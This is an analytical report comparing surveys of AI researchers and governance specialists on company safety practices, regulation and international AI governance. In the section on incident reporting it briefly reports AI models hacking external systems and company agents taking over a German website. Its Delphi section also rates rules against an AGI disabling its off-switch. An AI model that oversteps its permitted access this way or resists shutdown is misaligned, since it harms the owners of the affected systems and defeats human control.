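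Support for pre-publication review may depend on the details of the proposal. In 2019, 59% of machine learning researchers surveyed by Zhang and colleagues supported a review of at least an hour. In 2023, 98% of respondents agreed that AGI companies should "conduct an internal review to assess potential harms" before publishing research. The 2023 proposal is much less demanding, but wording can't explain the whole gap, because the two groups were very different and the 2023 question covered only AGI companies.

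Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that abstract wording probably raised agreement, but call this "a feature, not a bug" because people can work out the details of a popular practice later. They also admit that they did not ask respondents for their reasons or specify when companies should adopt each practice, so some respondents may have been thinking of the next year or two and others of the period just before AGI.

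This defense works for the paper's stated purpose of finding practices worth developing. It works less well for the advice to regulators, who have to decide the details that the statements omit. In January 2026, almost three years after 50 of 51 experts had agreed that companies should commission audits, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) was still setting out how to make third-party assessment of leading AI companies rigorous.

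In one of the quoted criticisms, the evaluator finds it hard to see how the results support the paper's conclusion that AGI companies need to improve their risk management. The survey alone doesn't support it, because it records what respondents want and not what companies do. Combined with the paper's search of public information, the survey does support the weaker claim that most of these experts wanted structures which the companies did not appear to have.

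The survey team has not replied in the comments on Reinstein and Pacchiardi's post. Reinstein commented to call for a follow-up survey with more careful sample selection and question design.

### Three practices since 2023

By 2026, companies and legislators had begun to settle some of the details the statements left open, and their decisions don't always match the respondents' answers.

**Third-party evaluation.** At the time of the survey, OpenAI had let an outside group test GPT-4 for risky behavior and said it planned to commission audits. Schuett and colleagues found no comparable statement on audits from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would give outside evaluators permanent access (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). They would have roughly the same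 access as an employee. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Amodei wants them to report incidents, examine models during training and check whether a company follows its safety practices. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that "we will do the same", according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

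On paper, this promise goes further than the 2023 statement, which called only for an audit before deployment. But each company made the promise about its own conduct and could withdraw it.

In the survey, 47 of 51 respondents agreed that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Company staff agreed less strongly on average (1.36) than the others (1.91), though the difference was again not statistically significant. Anthropic had made a related pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

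The 2023 statement that 92% of experts agreed with doesn't mention competitors, so a respondent could have agreed with it while assuming that every company would pause together. Respondents were not asked the harder question of whether a company should stop when its rivals won't. The 92% figure therefore isn't enough to conclude that Anthropic abandoned something experts wanted.

Amodei's September 2026 plan addresses the problem by spreading the burden across companies and governments. He wanted companies to slow down without halting training altogether. He proposed three steps: companies would accept embedded evaluators, AI companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits, and governments would then coordinate with authoritarian states. Outlook India reports that he acknowledged the last step would be considerably harder. Anthropic adopted only the first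 step on its own, which is also the only one the 2023 statements come close to covering.

In a 2023 survey, 96% of experts supported AGI companies reporting accidents and near misses to state actors and each other, but companies have done this unevenly. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed another case of one of its models hacking external systems. Meanwhile, Prothom Alo cited a Reuters report that OpenAI officials had kept quiet about an incident in which the company's agents took over a German website.

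Some company leaders now ask for much more government involvement than their staff endorsed in 2023, when notifying a state actor before deployment scored only 0.55 among company respondents. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California, New York and Illinois. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could hasten those risks. A government agency could block or withdraw a model that failed, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A chief executive's essay is weak evidence of employees' views, so it doesn't show that opinion inside Anthropic has changed.

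In a follow-up essay in November, Amodei set out five elements that he thinks AI legislation should contain at a minimum. He would base the testing agency on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. Such an agency could keep an unsafe AI model off the American market, but it would have no power to inspect a data center in China. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that audits are needed, but in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate".

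## How wider groups of AI researchers think AI should be regulated

In 2023, Schuett and colleagues surveyed a small group of experts, most of whom had worked on AGI safety and governance. Four other surveys, published between 2023 and 2026, covered larger and more varied groups, including many people who build or study AI but may not have thought much about how to govern it. The questions in these surveys were very different, so their percentages can't be averaged.

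### Who answered

In the summer of 2023, the polling company Generation Lab emailed an online questionnaire to computer science professors for the news outlet Axios and two institutes at Syracuse University. According to Axios' *Exclusive survey*, 213 professors responded, from 65 of the 100 top-ranked computer science programs in the United States. Axios cautions that the professors' understanding of the technology may shape their views more than any expertise in politics.

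The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. A panel of 24 researchers wrote the report, which came out in March 2025 and summarizes the survey answers on each of its 17 topics (AAAI, 2025). Of the 475 respondents, 67% were mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, so the answers on ethics and safety come from people interested enough to pick that topic.

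*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,013 AI experts living in the United States and 5,410 American adults. Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. Some of the conferences were about business, policy or ethics, so the experts probably include a fair number of people who have never trained a model. Pew did not weight the experts' answers because no reliable figures exist for the whole population of AI experts, and it says the results represent only the experts who responded.

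The University College London (UCL) survey is the largest and most international of the four. O'Donovan and colleagues analyzed 4,260 responses from people working in 92 countries. A quarter of those who named a country worked in the United States, 11% in the United Kingdom and 8% in China. The questionnaire was only in English. About 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organizations, and 71% had PhDs.

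| Survey | Fielded | Respondents | Where they worked or lived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Axios | July–August 2023 | 213 computer science professors | United States |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 authors of AI papers | 92 countries |
| McClain and colleagues | August–October 2024 | 1,013 authors and presenters at AI conferences | United States |
| AAAI | By March 2025 | 475 members of the AAAI community | 53% North America, 20% Asia, 19% Europe |

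### A new agency or a global body

The professors' poll is the most useful of the four for international governance, because it made respondents choose between national and global regulators. Syracuse University's *Experts Say Federal Agency or Global Organization Should Govern AI* gives the full set of answers:

| Best way to regulate AI | Share of professors |
| --- | --- |
| A new federal "Department of AI" | 37% |
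| A global organization or treaty | 22% |
| Congress | 16% |
| The White House | 4% |
| The private sector | 3% |
| AI cannot be regulated | 14% |
| AI should not be regulated | 3% |

Syracuse's announcement says that a majority of the professors want a new federal agency or a global organization. That 59% majority combines the 37% who chose a federal agency with the 22% who chose a global organization. Comparing support for domestic and international regulation is more informative here. In total, 57% chose one of three parts of the US government, more than twice the share that chose a global organization.

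Even if the 213 professors who responded had been a random sample, the 22% would have a margin of error of about six percentage points in either direction. The federal agency's lead over the global option is too large to be explained by sampling error, but it could reflect which professors chose to answer.

The options also overlap, since Congress would have to pass a law to create a Department of AI. Respondents could pick only one option, so some of the 37% may also have been happy with a treaty.

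The 14% who said AI *cannot* be regulated were judging feasibility, while the other respondents were stating a preference. Some of the 14% may have wanted a treaty but thought it hopeless. Axios overlooks this group when it describes the professors as unified in the view that AI must be regulated. But only 3% said AI *should* not be regulated, so few opposed regulation in principle.

Just two months later, Gruetzemacher and colleagues got a very different result, with more than half of the conference authors they surveyed choosing the international option for managing the risks from advanced AI. Some of the gap may be due to the different samples, and their international option was also broader than the one offered to professors because it included non-governmental organizations. Splitting domestic responses across several options probably doesn't explain the gap, since the three parts of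 the US government together still drew more professors than the global option.

The subject of the question probably matters more. "Advanced AI" suggests future systems whose dangers cross borders, whereas the professors were choosing a regulator for AI in general. According to Axios, they were also more worried about discrimination and bias (42%) than about mass unemployment (22%). A national regulator can do a lot about discrimination without help from abroad. A professor could sensibly want a federal agency to deal with biased hiring software and a treaty to deal with systems that might escape human control, but the poll didn't offer that answer.

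### Stricter rules from a government they doubt

In Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), McClain and colleagues report that 56% of the experts surveyed were more concerned that the US government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far. About six in ten American adults said the same. Another 21% of the experts were unsure, so at most 23% were more concerned about the government going too far.

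The question asked experts to compare two fears, so the answers are weak evidence of how much regulation anyone wanted. An expert who wanted only modest rules but expected Congress to pass none would have chosen "not far enough", as would one who wanted a licensing system for every large model.

Fifty-three percent of these experts also had not too much confidence, or none, in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Since 56% feared weak regulation, at least 9% must have held both views, and the true share is probably much higher. One university expert whom Pew interviewed considered regulation very important but thought, judging by their hearings, that members of Congress did not understand AI at all.

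The experts were similarly skeptical of US companies, with 55% having little or no confidence in them to develop and use AI responsibly. This view was more common among experts at universities (60%) than among those at private companies (39%), though the two groups had similar views of the government.

Zhang and colleagues found no such general divide in 2019. Opinion at universities may have turned against companies in the five years between the surveys. But the 2019 survey asked about named companies and Pew asked about US companies in general, so the wording could explain some of the difference.

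Pew finished its survey on 31 October 2024, just before the presidential election, so the experts who answered questions about "the US government" were judging it under Joe Biden. Their answers are a poor guide to how much confidence they would have in the current administration.

The AAAI survey had a milder question on regulation, and 60.62% of those who answered chose regulation as a key strategy for AI safety. More of them chose multidisciplinary approaches (85.5%), education (74.38%) and technical research (71.88%). Respondents could choose several strategies, so they could include regulation without giving it much weight. Almost all the percentages in the chapter with these results correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160, so only about a third of the 475 respondents seem to have answered. In written comments, some respondents asked for enforceable safety standards and legal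 accountability, while others argued that regulation is ineffective because nobody upholds existing standards.

The 82% of professors who chose some kind of regulator can't be reliably ranked against the 61% of AAAI respondents and 56% of Pew experts, and the three groups may well hold the same views. The professors could avoid naming a regulator only by saying that AI couldn't or shouldn't be regulated, whereas the Pew experts could say that they weren't sure.

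### Responsibility, industry and open models

O'Donovan and colleagues mostly used agreement scales. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues were surprised by how many agreed, because developers of earlier technologies often shifted responsibility onto users.

The statement doesn't specify who would hold the creators responsible or how. It could describe a liability law, an international agreement, or just the opinion that engineers should take some of the blame when things go wrong. The same researchers tended to see the danger in how other people use AI. When they described their greatest worry in their own words, nearly a quarter mentioned misuse, malicious use, overuse or uncritical use. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence here of a division of moral labor, in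 which scientists are responsible for the research and society for its uses.

A more concrete question was about the text and images companies use to train their models. Only one in four respondents thought companies should be free to use anything publicly available, and more than 65% wanted some constraint. The strictest option, which 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers chose, allowed training only with the original creator's explicit permission. This is better evidence of support for regulation than most of the results above, because the restriction is specific and would cost AI companies a great deal. The similar figures for the two groups also suggest that working in industry doesn't by itself make people oppose costly rules.

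Most respondents agreed that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research. More than three-quarters of them worked at universities or other research organizations, so some may have agreed because they have less money and computing power than researchers at companies. Still, the result is consistent with the low confidence in companies that Pew found among university experts a few weeks later.

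Most also agreed that advanced AI models should be open source. O'Donovan and colleagues did not define the term and warned that respondents will have understood it in different ways. If it means that anyone can download a trained model, inspectors under an international agreement would have to catch a dangerous model before its release, because a government can't recall it once people around the world have copies.

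In 2019, only 22% of the researchers Zhang and colleagues surveyed said researchers must *always* share the trained model. A majority in favor of open source five years later doesn't necessarily mean opinion changed, because someone can think that models should generally be open and still make exceptions. A treaty would have to define the exceptions, and the statement in the UCL survey doesn't include any.

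### AGI and the case for a halt

RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) reports that a minority of respondents to the AAAI survey favored halting AGI research until there are ways to fully control such systems. The majority either did not support a halt or believed that nobody could enforce one.

People who oppose a halt in principle would also oppose a treaty that imposed one, but people who only consider it unenforceable might change their minds if someone showed them a workable system of inspections. RTInsights gives no figures for the two groups, so its account doesn't show how much of the opposition is about enforcement. The proposal was to halt research, which is broader than a ban on training models above a certain size.

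In another AAAI question, on research priorities, 77% of respondents chose "designing AI systems with an acceptable risk-benefit profile" over "the direct pursuit of AGI", which 23% preferred, as quoted by O'Donovan and colleagues. Respondents had to pick one, and the first option is much more attractive, since few engineers would say they want an unacceptable balance of risk and benefit. Even a researcher who opposes all regulation could easily choose the first option.

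In the same survey, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This may have reduced support for a halt, since people who don't expect research to lead to anything dangerous have little reason to stop it. The answers date from March 2025 at the latest, and AI has advanced a lot since then, so the same people might answer differently today.

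In the UCL survey, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed, and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. This is compatible with the AAAI result, because someone can believe that AGI will come eventually but not from today's methods. "Inevitable" is also ambiguous. It can mean that researchers will eventually develop AGI, which is consistent with supporting a ten-year pause, or that no government could prevent AGI, which would make a treaty against it pointless.

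O'Donovan and colleagues found that respondents who considered AGI inevitable were much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. If believing AGI is inevitable makes people give up on restraint, showing them that a halt could work might change some of their minds. But it is just as possible that wanting AGI soon makes people readier to believe that nothing can stop it, and a single survey isn't enough to determine which explanation is right.

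The UCL survey's most quoted result is that only 3% of AI researchers worry most about existential risk, the risk that advanced AI causes a catastrophic or irreversible disaster. The exact figure is 3.4%, or roughly 125 of the 3,718 people who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted the answers into about 50 categories. No single worry dominated, and the most common were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

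The 3.4% depends partly on how the team defined its categories. It separately counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). One answer filed under disempowerment describes humans gradually losing power as AI systems become more capable, which many people would call an existential risk. Because some answers went into more than one category, the five categories together cover at most 12% of the answers. Under this broader definition, such worries could be as common as those about malicious use, but they would still be a minority concern.

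The question also doesn't measure how many researchers take existential risk seriously. A respondent who wrote "jobs" might have ranked extinction second or might think it absurd, and the result would be the same. O'Donovan and colleagues present the 3% as a corrective to the emphasis on speculative, long-term risks in public debate. That is reasonable as a claim about what researchers worry about most, but it doesn't imply that the other 97% would reject a treaty aimed at catastrophic risks, because people often want protection from dangers that are not their main worry.

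The same caution applies to the researchers' optimism. Eighty-seven percent thought that AI's benefits at least balance its risks, and 9% thought that the risks are greater. But people can see a technology's benefits as balancing or outweighing its risks and still want strict safety rules, as many do with aviation. In another survey that O'Donovan and colleagues cite, by Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), the largest group of AI scientists (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

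### From regulation to international arrangements

Most of these results concern regulation by the United States or by an unspecified regulator. Support for such regulation doesn't necessarily imply support for international regulation, since a person can favor one and oppose the other. One of Pew's interviewees, who worked at a nonprofit, wanted guardrails but feared that the country would be "left behind" if it regulated too much. An agreement that also bound China might make strict rules acceptable to someone like this. Others might accept strict rules from their own government but object to foreign inspectors. Pew's question about whether the US government will go far enough doesn't distinguish between these two groups.

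Experts with little confidence in their national government don't necessarily support an international body. The US government would negotiate any treaty for the United States and be responsible for enforcing it at home, so an expert who thinks the government can't regulate AI effectively has some reason to doubt that it could do either well.

In the UCL survey, only 0.2% of researchers' answers about their greatest worry, from about seven people, mentioned geopolitics, a category that covers international competition and conflict driven by AI. Researchers also gave US-China competition low priority in 2019. This is limited evidence that few researchers think about AI in terms of the international rivalry that makes agreements between states seem necessary to many governance specialists. It doesn't show that researchers oppose such agreements.

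The UCL survey had respondents in 92 countries, including a few hundred in China, so it was better placed than the others to compare national views on an international regulator. However, the published paper doesn't report a question comparing national bodies with international ones. Francesca Rossi, the AAAI's president, says in the introduction to the society's report that rivalry between companies and countries makes international cooperation in AI research and innovation necessary. That is her own view, not a survey result, and scientists can cooperate on research without a treaty limiting what their governments or employers build.

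The professors' 22% is the clearest figure on international regulation in these four surveys, and it probably understates support because it counts only first choices. It also comes from one country, whose government could realistically regulate many of the leading AI companies by itself. Researchers in smaller countries have less reason to expect a national agency to be enough.

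## Which international measures AI governance specialists favor

The professors who picked "a global organization or treaty" could not say which kind they meant. People who work on AI governance should be able to give more specific answers, and three organizations have tried to collect them. Rethink Priorities, a think tank, sent out a survey in 2022. The Millennium Project, an international network of futures researchers, followed in 2023, and an advisory body to the UN Secretary-General published results in 2024. The Millennium Project's study is the most useful here because its report gives a rating for every measure.

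### Rethink Priorities and the funding question

Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it believed to be knowledgeable about longtermist AI governance, the part of the field concerned with AI's effects on humanity's long-run future. It received 107 responses (47%) in October and November 2022 and announced the survey in March 2023. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, commissioned the project.

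An "intermediate goal" was a goal for reducing extreme AI risk that was more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but less specific than a particular intervention. The questionnaire's example, from global health, was developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. An agreement between states to limit large training runs would be about as specific.

Respondents said how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 such goals, and could suggest others. They also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which they thought humanity could manage transformative AI with lasting good results. They estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

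How highly someone rates a goal for funding is an imperfect measure of how much they support it. Someone may want a treaty but rate it low because they think no grant could bring it closer. Someone else may doubt that a treaty is wise but still want to fund research on how one would work.

The announcement doesn't list the 53 goals or give any ratings, so readers can't use it alone to check a claim that these specialists back a particular international measure. Rethink Priorities put a summary of the results in a separate folder, initially available only on request. In July 2023 it opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept its policy on how readers may share the contents.

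The results also predate ChatGPT. In a comment on the Alignment Forum copy of *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, one of the team regretted that the survey came too early to reflect the political openings that followed, and expected that readers might notice odd omissions.

### How the Millennium Project ran its Delphi

A Delphi study is a survey in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024) reports on a Delphi study about AGI, which the team defined as general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as humans or better. Schuett and colleagues defined AGI only by its performance. The Millennium Project's definition may have raised support for strict controls, because an AI that rewrites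 itself sounds more alarming.

The study went through these steps:

1. The team wrote 22 questions about AGI and collected answers from 55 experts. The report describes the questions as submitted to all 55. According to slides that The Millennium Project (2023) prepared for a meeting in Dubai, the team interviewed about 25 people and "documented" another 30.
2. It used this material to draw up 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of global governance.
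3. It recruited a much wider panel through its national branches and other contacts, because it also wanted politicians, lawyers, diplomats, futurists and ethicists.
4. From 15 November to 31 December 2023, participants scored the requirements, with 10 as the top mark, and rated how effective each model would be. Most Delphi studies have separate rounds. Here people could come back as often as they liked, read the others' comments and edit their own.
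5. Staff condensed the comments and calculated the share of participants who gave each requirement a 9 or a 10.

The report contains no early ratings to compare with the final ones, so readers cannot tell whether seeing other people's comments changed anyone's mind.

338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 of them gave at least one answer. (The report also says that 113 gave none, which would leave 225.) The project's later book, *Future AI* (2026), describes a survey of 335 people, which must include people who signed in but gave no answers.

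### High marks for aims, lower marks for means

The questions about requirements covered only nonmilitary AGI. Four of the six also assumed that a UN agency would certify how each country licenses AGI, and were about what the agency's design or certification process should include. Respondents who opposed such an agency could still rate its features highly.

Respondents gave the highest ratings to rules about how the AI itself behaves. Seventy-five percent gave a 9 or 10 to the rule that an AGI must not disable a human-controlled off-switch or prevent people from intervening. Seventy-four percent rated the rule that an AGI must identify itself as AI that highly, and 73% did so for keeping unauthorized people and machines from operating or changing it. Any country could adopt these rules without an international agreement.

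The table below gives a selection of the other measures, grouped by whom the report addresses them to in its recommendations.

| Measure | Addressed to | Rated 9 or 10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AGI cannot switch itself or other AGIs on or off | Developers | 66% |
| Proof of safety before the UN certifies a national license | Developers | 57% |
| Audit of training material for biases and values | Developers | 49% |
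| Continuous auditing through software built into the AGI | Developers | 29% |
| Strict security and vetting of personnel | Governments | 59% |
| Compliance with a possible UN convention on AGI | Governments | 57% |
| Unscheduled inspections by authorized third parties | Governments | 47% |
| Power to intercept chips and restrict electricity for serious repeat offenders | Governments and UN | 38% |
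| Deterring dangerous AGI arms races | UN | 66% |
| Early warning of artificial superintelligence | UN | 59% |
| Random access to AGI code to review its ethics | UN | 40% |
| UN governance software in all AGIs | UN | 33% |
| Learning from the verification of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties | UN | 28% |

Participants liked the idea of a UN agency that deters arms races much more than they liked the tools it might use. The widest gap is between deterrence itself (66%) and learning from existing arms control treaties (28%). Some participants thought poorly of those treaties, and pointed out that international bodies had struggled to stop land mines and nuclear proliferation even though inspectors could see the weapons. The wording may also account for some of the gap, because "learn from" sounds duller than "deter dangerous arms races".

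The table counts an 8 the same as the lowest mark, so a low figure doesn't mean that most people opposed the measure. The scores also combine what participants wanted with what they thought possible, and in at least one case with tactics. One participant liked UN governance software but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. Another gave both unscheduled inspections and access to code an 8, doubting that the UN could manage either. A third gave early warning of superintelligence a 10 mainly to make discussion of it more likely.

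Participants' comments on inspections and access to code are more informative than the percentages. One participant objected that companies would refuse to hand over training data because leaks could create security holes, and that nobody could audit trillions of tokens (the text fragments models train on) anyway. Another expected some countries to reject UN access to code and suggested a compromise: national agencies would have access and report to the UN. Some treaty proposals divide the work similarly, but participants didn't rate this version.

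The report's recommendations barely reflect the scores. Its list for the UN begins with learning from the weapons treaties, the requirement that scored lowest of all 41. A reader who saw only the list would probably assume that this requirement had scored highest.

### Five models, none with a clear majority

Participants then rated how effective each of five models of global governance would be. The percentages below are calculated from the report's counts. Two are one percentage point lower than the published figures, which are sums of rounded numbers.

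| Model | High or very high | 50/50 | Low or very low | Ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A body of governments, companies and others, assisted by narrow AI systems | 50% | 30% | 20% | 179 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares work with existing bodies for telecommunications, trade and development | 46% | 29% | 24% | 184 |
| Decentralized AGI that nobody owns | 45% | 30% | 25% | 187 |
| The most powerful chips in a few centers under international supervision, with equal access by treaty | 42% | 23% | 36% | 180 |
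| A UN AI agency with one division for narrow AI and another for AGI | 41% | 33% | 26% | 190 |

The order of the models means very little. The first got 90 favorable ratings and the second 85. Six listed participants gave the Millennium Project or its Mexican branch as their affiliation, so the organizers and their colleagues could have decided which model came first. The report doesn't show how they voted.

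The model that pools chips divided participants most. Of the five models, it is the closest to the compute limits in treaty drafts such as the one by Scher and colleagues. More than a third of participants expected it to work badly. Some feared that countries outside the treaty would build an unregulated AGI. One thought the plan would take away developers' profits, require governments to give up their own systems, and create a very attractive target for hackers. Another thought ordinary computers would soon be enough to build AGI, which would make special centers pointless. In the model's favor, one participant compared limits on the resources behind AGI to restrictions on uranium enrichment.

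These ratings are only a rough guide to opinion on compute limits. The model combined international supervision with equal access for every member, but Scher's draft does not promise equal access. An American official might accept the supervision but refuse to share the chips, while a participant from Ecuador might mainly want the access.

Participants gave almost the same share of favorable ratings to a UN agency and to an AGI that nobody owns, although the two are close to opposites. They never had to choose between the two. Several commented that decentralized development would happen whatever governments did, so some may have rated it highly because they expected it.

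The team asked how effective each model would be, without specifying at what or asking whether governments should adopt it. Respondents could therefore rate a model as effective without wanting it adopted. Similarly, more than 70% of respondents to the Council on Foreign Relations survey *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* thought that a binding treaty or a serious AI accident would make governance more coherent, though they presumably did not want an accident.

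In its summary, the Millennium Project claims that most of the panel agreed AGI governance must be both global and national, though it did not ask this in any of the 12 questions. The claim may be a fair reading of the comments, several of which were proposals for international standards that each country would enforce itself, as in aviation. Other participants opposed giving the UN any enforcement powers, and one wanted a treaty with sanctions severe enough to make every country sign.

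### The UN's risk survey and the UN's recommendations

*Governing AI for Humanity* is the final report of an advisory body that António Guterres set up in October 2023. According to the UN, the body had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations. It commissioned a survey, the AI Risk Global Pulse Check, which the UN describes in its summary of the report as the most comprehensive global horizon scan of AI risks to date. The survey had more than 340 respondents, according to draft slides hosted by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The UN's description can't refer to the number of respondents, because the UCL team got answers about AI worries from more than ten times as many researchers in the same year.

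The survey measured 340 experts' views on risk, which are weak evidence of which institutions they want. Two people who are equally afraid of autonomous weapons may disagree completely about a treaty, because one wants a ban and the other wants their own country to build the weapons first. The survey therefore doesn't show that the experts backed the UN's proposals, which the 39 members wrote after more than 50 consultation sessions and 250 written submissions.

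The members made fairly modest recommendations. In the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), they proposed:

- a scientific panel, partly on the model of the IPCC, that would publish an annual report on what AI can do and what its risks are
- a policy dialogue twice a year, where states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents
- an exchange where standards organizations, companies and others would keep a register of definitions and look for gaps

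The report also calls for a network and a fund to help countries develop AI skills and resources, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The panel, the dialogue and the exchange would not stop anyone from building AI systems. The report discusses an international AI agency separately, in a section on institutional models, under a heading phrased as a question.

The members' concern about representation helps explain this choice. They found that seven countries had joined all seven of the non-UN AI initiatives they examined, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none. A dialogue that every state can attend addresses that problem directly, whereas data center inspections would not, since most of these countries have few data centers to inspect.

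For members, agreeing to the report was closer to signing a public statement than to answering a survey. The report calls itself a majority consensus and says no member is expected to endorse every point. It does not give the number of members who supported each recommendation, so a member could have preferred a much stronger agency and still put their name to the report.

Two of the proposals now exist in some form. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly approved a scientific panel of 40 experts by 117 votes to 2 (Euronews, 2026). China, Russia and the United States' European allies voted in favor, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. In July, UN News (2026) quoted a description of the UN's Global Dialogue as the organization's first platform for discussing AI governance. Since the United States opposed a panel that writes reports, it is unlikely to accept UN inspectors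 soon, even if specialists favor them.

### The measures or the people?

Each organization recruited specialists from a different pool. Rethink Priorities chose people for their knowledge of longtermist governance, a field that attracts those who already take extreme AI risk seriously, so its list probably leaned toward safety-minded people, as Schuett and colleagues' list did.

The Millennium Project recruited much more widely, both through its branches and through an invitation on its website. The website also gave the access code that visitors had to enter along with an email address. Nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so a response rate can't be calculated.

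The published list has a little over 200 names. It includes Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and people from RAND, the OECD and Peking University, but also two science fiction authors, a planetarium employee and five people from the Spanish firm LKS. The list is better described as a network of people interested in the future than as a panel of specialists, though some of them may know a great deal about AI governance. Sixty percent gave a 9 or 10 to respecting Asimov's three laws of robotics, which one participant dismissed as a plot device that Asimov himself kept making fun of. The people Rethink Priorities surveyed would probably have given the laws less support.

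The network reached some regions that other surveys mostly miss. According to the report, 39% of people were in Europe, 22% in North America, 19% in Latin America, 17% in Asia and 3% in Africa. These percentages are consistent with a total of about 306 people, far more than the number who gave answers, so they probably describe everyone who signed in and stated a region.

Seventeen of the listed participants gave addresses in China, enough for a tentative comparison with the others, but the report doesn't break down any rating by country. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes official Chinese support for UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, has an obvious interest in finding such statements. The statements are good evidence of what the Chinese government is willing to say in public,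 but they don't show what Chinese specialists think or how much inspection Beijing would accept.

The selection of participants probably raised overall support in the Delphi, because people who consider international governance of AGI a waste of time have little reason to rate 41 requirements for it. Even so, fewer than half of the participants expected a UN AGI agency to be highly effective. That is a rather weak result from a panel that probably favored international governance, unless many supporters of decentralized AI took part and lowered the ratings.

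How respondents were recruited explains less of the differences between measures, because mostly the same people rated all of them. They gave top marks far more often to deterring arms races than to access to code or embedded software. But a panel of arms control experts might have reversed part of that order, since they would know more about what verification has achieved.

The people behind these studies also overlap. According to The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly asked Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project to form and chair an expert panel on AGI on the basis of the project's work. Glenn and Russell had both taken part in the Delphi. Russell then joined Glenn's panel, and his warning about AGI appears on the cover of the Delphi report. Any agreement between the panel and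 the Delphi that the UN should act therefore partly reflects the views of the same people.

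## What foreign policy experts expect of international AI governance

Participants in the Millennium Project's study rated how well five models of global governance would work. People who know how states bargain are better placed to judge whether governments will ever adopt such a model. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American think tank and membership organization, surveyed such people between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, is mostly about what the world will look like in 2035 and has no questions about what governments should do.

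### The respondents

CFR emailed its individual and corporate members and the members of the Council of Councils, its international network of foreign policy institutes. It received 362 responses, of which 237 covered the whole questionnaire and 119 covered only the first two of its four sections. CFR doesn't explain the other six. The questions about treaties were in the third section, so about a third of respondents didn't answer them. CFR doesn't say how many people it emailed, so the response rate is unknown.

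CFR describes its respondents as voices "from around the world", but 84% of the 232 who gave details about themselves were based in North America, 5% in Europe and 3% in East Asia and the Pacific. That 3% is about seven people, from a region that includes Japan and South Korea as well as China, so the survey is close to useless for finding out what Chinese experts expect. Among respondents who gave their age, 41% were 65 or older and 1% were under 35.

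Most respondents were foreign policy experts by their own account. On a five-point scale, 73% rated their familiarity with international relations or global governance at 4 or 5, while 39% rated their familiarity with AI's technical development that highly. But only 28% named international relations or security studies as their main field. A third worked in the private sector outside AI, 12% worked for national governments, and 10% (about 23 people) worked for AI companies or in AI infrastructure. The study is therefore partly an expert survey and partly an elite survey, and its results probably reflect the views of the American foreign policy establishment better than those of AI specialists.

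### Two sliders

Respondents began by setting two sliders, each from 0 to 100. One was about how many actors would be able to build frontier AI in 2035, from two or three (0) to dozens (100). The other was about international governance, from all major countries following common rules with enforcement mechanisms (0) to each major country having its own competing framework (100).

CFR reports the governance results on a reversed scale, where a higher number means more coherence. The mean was 32 and the median 29. More than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50, and 52% gave one below 30.

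The reversal is easy to miss because CFR's note on coding gives the original direction and mentions only that the charts "are oriented for readability". A reader who saw a mean of 32 after reading the note would conclude that experts expect fairly coherent governance. On the original slider, the mean must have been about 68 and the median about 71. CFR's interpretation is almost certainly right because, in answer to a separate question, respondents also expected different markets and governments to adopt competing AI standards.

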